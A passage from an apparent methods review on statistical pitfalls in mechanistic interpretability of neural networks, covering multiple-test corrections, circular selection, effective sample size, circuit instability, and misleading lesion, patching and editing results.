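| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.00035 | 0.00069 |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.00035 | 0.00104 |
| 4 | 0.0015 | 0.00035 | 0.00139 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 0.00035 | 0.00174 |
| 6 | 0.0040 | 0.00035 | 0.00208 |

Bonferroni selects two heads and Benjamini-Hochberg selects five. Benjamini-Hochberg includes the fourth head, which misses its own limit, because the fifth meets its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way, and it applies to the list as a whole. In a list of 40 heads, about two may be false positives, and the heads that only just made the list are the most likely to be false. This is acceptable when screening heads for further tests, but not when making a claim about one particular head.

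The maximum-statistic permutation test also controls the family-wise error rate, but it accounts for how the tests are related. The researcher recalculates every statistic after each shuffle and records only the largest, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes for brain images. A head's corrected p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as the head's own statistic. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that this works because there is a false positive somewhere exactly when the largest statistic exceeds the threshold.

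In the earlier sign-flip example, lesioning a head caused drops of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 on five prompts, for a total of 2.0 and a one-sided p-value of 2/32. Suppose the researcher also lesioned a second head, with drops of 0.8, −0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1. Each of the 32 sign patterns applies to both heads at once. The larger of the two totals is at least 2.0 in three patterns, two because of the first head and one because of the second. The first head's corrected p-value is therefore 3/32, or 0.094, while a Bonferroni correction would double 2/32 to 0.125.

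With 144 heads, 999 shuffles allow a corrected p-value as low as 0.001, because the reference distribution already includes the correction. If all the heads were copies of one another, the largest statistic would equal each head's own, and the test would make no correction. The researcher should divide each head's average effect by its standard error before taking the maximum. Otherwise, one head with very variable effects could produce most of the maxima and hide effects in the others.

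All three corrections have to cover every test the researcher ran, not just those in the final report. Someone who tried three kinds of lesion and two scores on every head ran 864 tests.

### How recent studies correct

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is common in recent work. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested a proposed circuit for sycophancy and lying in six models with three kinds of intervention, and 14 of the 18 results remained significant after correction. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which studied networks trained on gene activity, corrected across 95 p-values, and 63 remained significant. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about three of those 63 could be false positives.

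*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) involves many more tests. For every pair of components, Wang used the weights to calculate how closely the directions one writes to the residual stream match the directions the other reads. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one can feed the other. Each pair has three possible channels, because the first head can affect the second's queries, keys or values. That makes 28,512 candidate connections, and testing each at 5% without correction would produce about 1,400 false positives if none were real.

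The choice of null hypothesis mattered as much as the correction. Compared with randomly rotated weights, 47% of the candidates were at least two standard deviations above chance. No correction would remove most of these, because trained heads do differ from randomly rotated ones. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same type that spanned the same number of layers, and scored it by its distance from their median, divided by a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. Wang then converted the scores to p-values using a normal distribution and applied Benjamini-Hochberg to each type separately, which left 1,051 connections.

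The 5% false discovery rate would allow about 53 false positives among the 1,051 selected connections, but it assumes that the strengths of typical connections follow a normal distribution. If the distribution has a longer upper tail, more of the selected connections will be ordinary ones. The map also shows only which heads could communicate, not which do so on a given prompt.

Grouping the connected heads gave five communities. One contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which continue repeated text. When Wang fixed the outputs of that community's 30 heads at their averages, the model lost 94.7% of its copying ability. Doing the same to five random sets, matched for size and layers, removed a median of 1.9%. With only five random sets, the p-value can't be below 1/6. A bigger limitation is that the five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8% of copying, so almost any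 set that included them would reduce copying more than a random set. A better control would keep those five and draw the other 25 at random from the same layers, which would test whether the community's other 25 heads matter more to copying than random ones.

### Finding and testing on the same prompts

If a researcher picks a region because lesioning it hurt performance on certain prompts, the region will look important on those prompts whether or not it is. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this double dipping, which means using the same data to select something and then test it. They checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found double dipping in 57. They don't conclude that all 57 were wrong, because some distortions are small and a paper's main claim may not rest on the distorted result.

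A simulation with pure noise shows how large the distortion can be. Each of 144 heads has a true lesion effect of zero, and the measured change in log-probability varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, so each head's average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05. We then pick the five heads with the largest averages and measure them again on 100 new prompts. Over many runs, the averages would be about as follows.

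| Rank on the first prompts | Effect on the first prompts | Effect on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.093 | 0 |

The five heads have an average effect of 0.108 on the first prompts. If the heads' errors are independent, this average is 4.8 standard errors above zero, and a researcher who ignored the selection would report a p-value below one in a million. Using 10,000 prompts would reduce the average effect to about 0.011 but leave the p-value just as small, because the standard error would shrink in proportion.

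Comparing the five selected heads with random sets of five on the same prompts doesn't help. No other five heads can have a higher average, so 1,000 random draws will give p = 1/1001 even when every effect is noise.

The remedy is to choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another, as Huang did. The effects of all 144 heads had nearly the same ranking on both sets (a rank correlation of 0.974), so noise had little influence on Huang's choice. Splitting the prompts also reduces the number of tests to correct for. Testing five chosen heads on new prompts requires p-values of 0.05/5 = 0.01, which 99 draws per head can reach. Correcting for all 144 heads would require 2,879 draws per head.

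Splitting the data doesn't protect a researcher who repeats the experiment until something is significant, because that turns one test into several. Huang tested whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic and got p = 0.078. Huang then committed in advance to a single rerun with 500 prompts and reported its result, p = 0.274.

Double dipping can distort the results even when the region really matters. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They selected its voxels by the difference between A and D, correcting properly for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. Although there was no true difference between A and B, 20 of 100 simulations found one at the 5% level. The selection had favoured voxels where noise happened to raise the response to A. The same bias would arise if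 a researcher picked attention heads for their effect on behaviour X and then used the same prompts to test whether they matter more for X than for Y.

Selecting prompts after seeing the results can be as circular as selecting regions that way. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in a group of neurons, divide the neurons by baseline activity, and find that activity rose in the low group. Measurements that were low partly by chance tend to rise anyway. Similarly, a researcher who finds no average lesion effect could pick out the prompts where the score fell and report that the region matters for that kind of prompt. The researcher could test this claim on new prompts of the same kind.

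Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing regions without using lesion effects, as Hod and colleagues did with their clusters. A third set of prompts helps when researchers have to choose settings as well as regions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* divided 1,500 prompts per condition into 1,050 for finding circuits, 225 for choosing how many edges to keep and 225 for the final test.

The score used to choose a region can still favour the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used 100 prompts at a time to find circuits and separate prompts to evaluate them. Some circuits matched the original model's outputs more closely than others of the same size but did worse on the task. In one set of such cases, choosing the closer match lowered task performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

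### What counts as one observation

The number of prompts can greatly overstate the amount of evidence. Suppose a researcher fills in each of ten sentence templates 100 times, lesions region A and measures the drop in the logit difference. The average drops for the ten templates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.5, and the overall average is 0.22. Within each template, the drops have a standard deviation of 0.5.

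Treating the 1,000 prompts as independent gives a standard error of 0.021, so the average is more than ten standard errors from zero. Treating the ten template averages as the observations gives a standard error of 0.14 and a p-value of about 0.16. The first analysis shows that the lesion lowers the average score on these ten templates, but the second shows that another ten might well give a different answer.

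A standard formula converts the number of prompts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of prompts, m is the number per template, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between templates. Here ρ is about 0.45, so the 1,000 prompts are worth about 22. Writing 1,000 more prompts from the same templates would barely change that number.

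Differences between templates matter in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the Mary-and-John task in three models. The circuits fell into families matching the prompt templates, which is another reason to keep each template's prompts together when splitting the data.

A permutation test has to shuffle the units that the claim generalises over. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* makes this point about brain scans. Successive scans of one person resemble each other, so a researcher drawing conclusions about a population has to treat people, not scans, as interchangeable. The options for networks are as follows.

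| What the researcher resamples | What stays fixed | What the result generalises to |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts within each template | The templates and the trained network | Other ways of filling in these templates, in this network |
| Templates | The trained network | Other templates of the same kind, in this network |
| Training runs | The architecture, training data and training method | Other networks trained in the same way, on these templates |
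| Templates and training runs | The architecture, training data and training method | Other such networks on other such templates |

Results from one trained network support claims about that network only, however many prompts and templates the researcher uses. Suppose lesion effects vary between templates with a standard deviation of 0.45 and between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the two sources of variation add up, the standard error for ten templates and six runs is √(0.45²/10 + 0.30²/6), or 0.19. Increasing the number of templates to 1,000 reduces it only to 0.12, because more templates don't reduce the uncertainty from having only six runs. With a single run, the researcher can't estimate the variation between runs.

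Many published models have only one training run. Researchers can still study such a model in detail, but they should limit their claims to that model and not attribute the result to its architecture. Testing models from several families broadens the evidence, although a handful of available models isn't a random sample of any population.

### How much discovered circuits vary

A test of a region treats that region as fixed, but a search might have found a different one with slightly different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this by repeating circuit searches many times. They used a form of attribution patching on three tasks: the Mary-and-John task, the greater-than task with years, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. In one set of experiments they bootstrapped the prompts, drawing 100 datasets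 at random with replacement, so that each dataset left out some prompts and repeated others.

They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of the same size that share 72% of their edges have an index of 0.56.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
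| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mary and John | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary and John | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
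| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

The bootstrap average is 0.561. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and only one of the eight combinations has an average that high.

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did. The bootstrap circuits were also much worse at matching the model. For Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary-and-John task, their predictions differed from the model's on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. A bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, but that seems unlikely to cause so large a difference. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the amount of data, so the 0.561 is weaker evidence about sampling error than it first appears.

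The index also penalises small circuits. When Méloux and colleagues varied the search settings in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the Mary-and-John circuits had between 3 and 12 edges. Replacing one edge of a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the suggested minimum.

Changing the settings could still produce circuits with little overlap. On the greater-than task, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges, with only three edges in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, so checking how well each circuit worked wouldn't have shown which to prefer.

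Part of the variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges of GPT-2 small directly, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With attribution patching, the variation often exceeded the average. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce even this larger variation to about a tenth of the average, so repeated searches should consistently select the strongest edges, but one search could include edges near the cut-off that the next leaves out.

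The results on GPT-2 small fit this account. The 330 searches for the greater-than circuit, which used different data and settings, selected only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges between them. The paper's table of edges lists four that appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, although a figure caption gives seven. The searches therefore drew on a small part of the network, but the resulting circuits differed in many of their edges.

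### Different circuits that work alike

Researchers often take a difference between two circuits as evidence that the network uses two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested that inference by changing the words in a task while keeping the task the same. Five Pythia models had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. The words came from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture. Three searches for each condition in each model gave the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

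Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The confidence interval for the gap excludes zero in every model, so word frequency affects which edges a search selects. But in Pythia-1.4B, two searches within the same band had an index of only 0.385. Someone who ran one search per band and found an index of 0.366 might have reported that the model handles rare and common words differently. To support that claim, they would need to repeat the search within each band and compare the indices.

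A permutation test could make this comparison by shuffling the band labels among a model's 15 circuits. It should shuffle whole circuits, because each one belongs to 14 pairs and the pairs aren't independent.

The circuits also looked specialised when the study tested them on each other's words. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. However, the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for more common words, which could explain the difference without any specialisation.

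To test for specialisation directly, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges were specialised, they should have helped that condition most. They helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much, depending on the model. The small remaining advantage was statistically significant when the lesions used activations from altered prompts, but not when they used average activations. Only 1% to 2% of the added edges appeared in all three searches, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to every condition. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

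Finding no specialisation is convincing only if the method could have detected it. The study therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and lesions confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. The same search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six. On the copying task, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones.

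The way researchers run circuits can hide how much the circuits differ. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, not just the edges the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can appear sufficient because of edges that aren't part of it.

Keeping only the edges that appeared in most of the repeated searches raised accuracy by about 5 points over single searches. A researcher can then report a set of edges that doesn't depend on one sample of prompts, along with how often each edge appeared. The study used one trained network of each of five sizes, so the result applies only to those five networks. Retraining them could change which edges are stable.

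## Why a significant lesion effect can still point to the wrong place

A researcher can name region A in advance, correct for every test and reproduce the lesion effect on new prompts, and still be wrong about what A does. The p-value applies to a null hypothesis such as "lesioning A does no more harm than lesioning a random region", but the published claim is usually broader, for instance that the behaviour is located in A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch as one of four ways an explanation can fail. The others are a form of explanation that fits the network poorly, several incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and estimation error, which is the only one of the four that more prompts help with.

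### Transistors that stop one game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and the Atari video game system. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and lesioned them one at a time by forcing each transistor's input high, which left it permanently on. They used three games as the behaviours (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and counted a game as lost if the system failed to draw its first frame.

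| Games lost after the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the chip's total.)

The simulation is deterministic, so a lesion that stops Donkey Kong stops it every time. If lesioning one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and lesioning another stopped only Space Invaders, the two results would form a complete double dissociation. Jonas and Kording nevertheless call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor grossly misleading, because transistors carry out simple functions such as adding binary digits.

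Suppose a transistor is part of the circuit for subtraction, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts before its first frame. Of the three, lesioning the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop any other program that subtracts. It is just as easy to mistake a shared operation for a specific behaviour in a language model. Attention heads that track whether a quotation mark is still open would look like a "dialogue region" if dialogue were the only behaviour tested that used quotation marks. A researcher can check for this mistake by testing whether the lesion also impairs unrelated tasks that need the same operation.

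Jonas and Kording blame the choice of behaviours as well as the lesions. They think lesioning the processor would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly which code it was running, or had made it repeat a single operation. Researchers who study language models have more of this control because they write the prompts. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, for example, came fairly close to isolating one operation by comparing two grammars with identical vocabularies.

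The proportions in the table probably don't carry over to neural networks. About 44% of the chip's transistors are indispensable to all three games, whereas lesioning a typical attention head in GPT-2 small has little effect.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Even a circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may be one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its possible circuits and run each one with everything else removed. Eighty-five of these circuits gave the right answer every time.

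The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of 535.8 ways that fit their activations, or about 45,500 ways across all the circuits. A search in the opposite direction began with an algorithm and tested for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. Two algorithms alone gave 159 perfect matches.

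A researcher who found any one of the 85 circuits could report a successful sufficiency test. The number overstates how much the circuits disagree, though, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Choosing the sparsest circuit would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that it didn't leave only one explanation. They also question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

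XOR is also easy to match by chance. It has only four possible inputs, so a circuit that gave arbitrary yes-or-no answers would get all four right one time in 16. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the decline was not significant beyond four gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because that search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

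Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, and combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network. They accept that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

Evidence from language models is somewhat more encouraging. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. It tested all 16,384 subsets of each model's 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. By the paper's criterion, the smallest sufficient set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. A search through all 144 heads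 found exactly one sufficient pair in each of those five. The smallest sufficient set can therefore be unique within one trained network, at least for a fixed criterion and kind of component.

The answer can still change from one training run to the next. *Same behavior, different mechanism* also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest sufficient set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

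The claim that a behaviour is located in one circuit and not another requires that the other circuits fail to explain it. Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control the network. That is reasonable when prediction or control is the goal, but it doesn't support a claim about location.

### Patching a pathway the network doesn't use

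Some researchers look for a behaviour in a single direction of a component's activation space instead of in the whole component. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they replace only that part of the activation:

patched activation = a + (v·a′ − v·a)v,

where a is the activation on the current prompt and a′ the activation on another prompt. They often find v by distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for the direction whose patch changes the output as intended.

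*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. On input x the units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal, because h₁ isn't connected to the output and h₂ is always 0.

If we now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, along the direction that gives h₁ and h₂ equal weight, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch did not replace the signal, although the output makes it look that way, because h₃ is still 1. Instead, the patch used the difference in h₁ between the two runs to change h₂, which is normally dormant.

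Lesions can mislead in the same way. Replacing the activation along this direction with its average fixes the output at the average input, so the network loses its behaviour completely. But replacing h₁, h₂ or both with their averages does not change the output. It is therefore a warning sign when lesioning a direction has a large effect but lesioning the whole region that contains it has none.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use that signal to select the other name. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer.

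| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that the MLP's output weights transmit | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average, and a negative value means that the patch improved its performance on the task. Patching one direction in the MLP had a far larger effect than patching the whole layer. Most of the one-direction patch's effect depended on variation that the layer's output weights map to zero, as they do for at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions.

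A fairer control than random directions would be to run the same optimisation in components that play no part in the task.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also rejects genuine directions. The test patches only the part of a direction that the output weights transmit, and a much weaker effect counts as a sign of illusion. When Wu and colleagues patched only the transmitted part of h₃, the genuine direction in the three-unit network, the output rose from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the rise to 5 produced by the full patch.

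That figure depends on leaving the transmitted part shorter than length 1. Rescaling it, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of exactly 5, although a footnote in the reply predicts that rescaling would make the shortfall worse. But rescaling also lets the misleading direction pass the test, because a network with a single output has only one direction its output weights transmit. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. So the test can't tell the two apart in this network either way, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units would swap the two directions' roles. The objection doesn't necessarily apply to GPT-2 small, whose MLP has 768 outputs.

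Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak, because patching the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut the logit difference by about 50%. But the intact model was not close to a tie. Its average logit difference was 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1, so a fall of nearly half is substantial. Makelov and colleagues add that circuits often divide a signal among several components, and that three effects of this size combined would change the answer.

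The two groups agree about the location. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching a direction in the MLP switched about 4% of answers, while patching one in the residual stream switched 70%. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The two groups disagree about whether the MLP effect is an illusion or a fact about the network's geometry. Even if it is a fact, it shows what a patch can make the network do and doesn't establish that the network uses that direction in normal runs.

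### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Researchers sometimes check a localisation by editing the region and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two kinds of evidence agree, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly.

They used causal tracing to locate each fact. This method adds noise to the numbers that encode the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations in a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then used ROME, an editing method, to change one layer's weights so that the model would give a chosen false answer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best in layers with large tracing effects.

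Larger tracing effects did not predict greater editing success. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. Edits achieved an average of 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the ceiling can't fully explain the figures. Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and several editing methods. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

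Tracing added the most for an edit that forced the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing itself. The gain was about 3 points (p < 0.0001), too little to help anyone choose a layer.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, the first about where the model carries a fact on its way to the answer and the second about where a change can override that fact. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism by which an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. They found that a ROME-style edit is approximately equivalent to patching one direction, so it can act through a dormant pathway.

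The traced location can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring where models store facts, traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three phrasings. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a sentence calling it the city's most iconic structure. This is only one fact, and results tended to fall in a similar part of the model. Still, a trace from a single prompt isn't enough to identify a specific layer.

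Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that even a comparison with random regions can mislead when the evidence comes from edits. They selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished truthful from untruthful answers. Adding a fixed direction to the output of these heads made the model's answers more truthful. The same kind of edit at 16 random sets of 16 heads had a much smaller effect (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). With only 16 random sets, a p-value this small must depend on further assumptions.

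Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as an edit across all the model's attention layers. Of 24 heads drawn at random and edited one at a time, five matched the full edit, and none of the five had activations that distinguished truthful answers well. If those 24 are representative, about a fifth of the model's heads would do the same, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 42%.

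The first comparison therefore showed only that the selected heads suited one particular edit, not that truthfulness was located in them, though they did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Veitch did not lesion the heads, so their results weaken the case for using edits to locate a behaviour more than the case for using lesions. A trained edit adds something new to the network, and a head can transmit it without normally contributing to truthful answers.

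### Checking a test on networks with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often a localisation test goes wrong by running it on networks where they already know which region is responsible for the behaviour. The test can flag a region that plays no part in the behaviour (a false positive) or fail to flag a responsible region (a miss).

Suppose a researcher has 86 networks, each with one responsible region and one idle region of the same size, and tests both regions at the 5% level. A valid test should flag about four of the idle regions. Nine or more would be suspicious, since a valid test would flag that many only about 3% of the time. If the test flags 60 of the responsible regions, its power is about 70%.

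There are several ways to obtain a known answer.

| System | How researchers know the answer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | It has had no training, so it has learned no mechanism | Can reveal false positives but not misses |
| Compiled transformer | A compiler wrote the weights from a program | The weights are unlike those that training produces |
| Network trained to follow a set circuit | Training penalised departures from the circuit | The networks are small and each does one task |
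| Network trained with gradient routing | Chosen examples could change only a chosen region | Other regions may still contribute |
| Ordinary network, searched exhaustively | Researchers tested every subset of its parts | Feasible only for a few parts at a time |

Shi and colleagues' compiled circuits belong to the second type. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 transformers of the third type, trained by gradient descent to implement circuits, including some from the same compiler. The training procedure swaps activations between inputs and penalises the network unless its output changes as the intended circuit's would. It also penalises any influence from parts outside the circuit. An earlier training method without this second penalty produced networks that did not implement the circuits correctly.

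*InterpBench* used these networks to compare search methods. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those that matter, was substantially better at finding the true circuits than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. ACDC's performance did not differ significantly from that of a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several intermediate points. This is encouraging for the gradient method, which is faster, but it doesn't show that the two perform equally well.

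Each of these networks performs a single small task, so a method that works on them may still fail on a large language model, where thousands of behaviours share the same parts. Failure on these networks is more informative, because a method that can't find the circuit in a simple network is unlikely to find one in a much larger model.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models and scores circuits largely by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. Researchers can use these scores to rank methods, but not to count false positives when the true circuit is unknown. Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits would all get perfect accuracy scores. An exhaustive search like the one in *Same behavior, different mechanism* partly solves this problem. Once researchers know that exactly one pair of heads is sufficient in a model, they can check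 whether a faster method finds that pair.

Gradient routing gives researchers more control over where a network learns. During training, they mask the gradients so that chosen examples update only a chosen region. In a two-hemisphere network, for instance, they could use word examples to update only the left side and face examples to update only the right, then see whether a lesion test recovers the intended lateralisation. However, the mask doesn't control which parts the network uses afterwards. The right side might learn something from faces that also helps with words, so if lesioning it impaired word performance, that result wouldn't necessarily be a false positive.

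A benchmark can also miss the errors described in this section if every region other than the responsible one is idle. A lesion test would correctly find no effect in an idle region, but it would find one in a region that supports every task, which a researcher might then report as specific to one behaviour. Benchmark networks should therefore include a region that several tasks share, a duplicate of the responsible region, and a dormant pathway that only an intervention can activate. The benchmark should score the researcher's final claim as well as the p-value. Researchers can already do this with the processor that Jonas and Kording studied, because engineers know what each of its modules does and can mark a method wrong if it identifies a transistor as specific to Donkey Kong.
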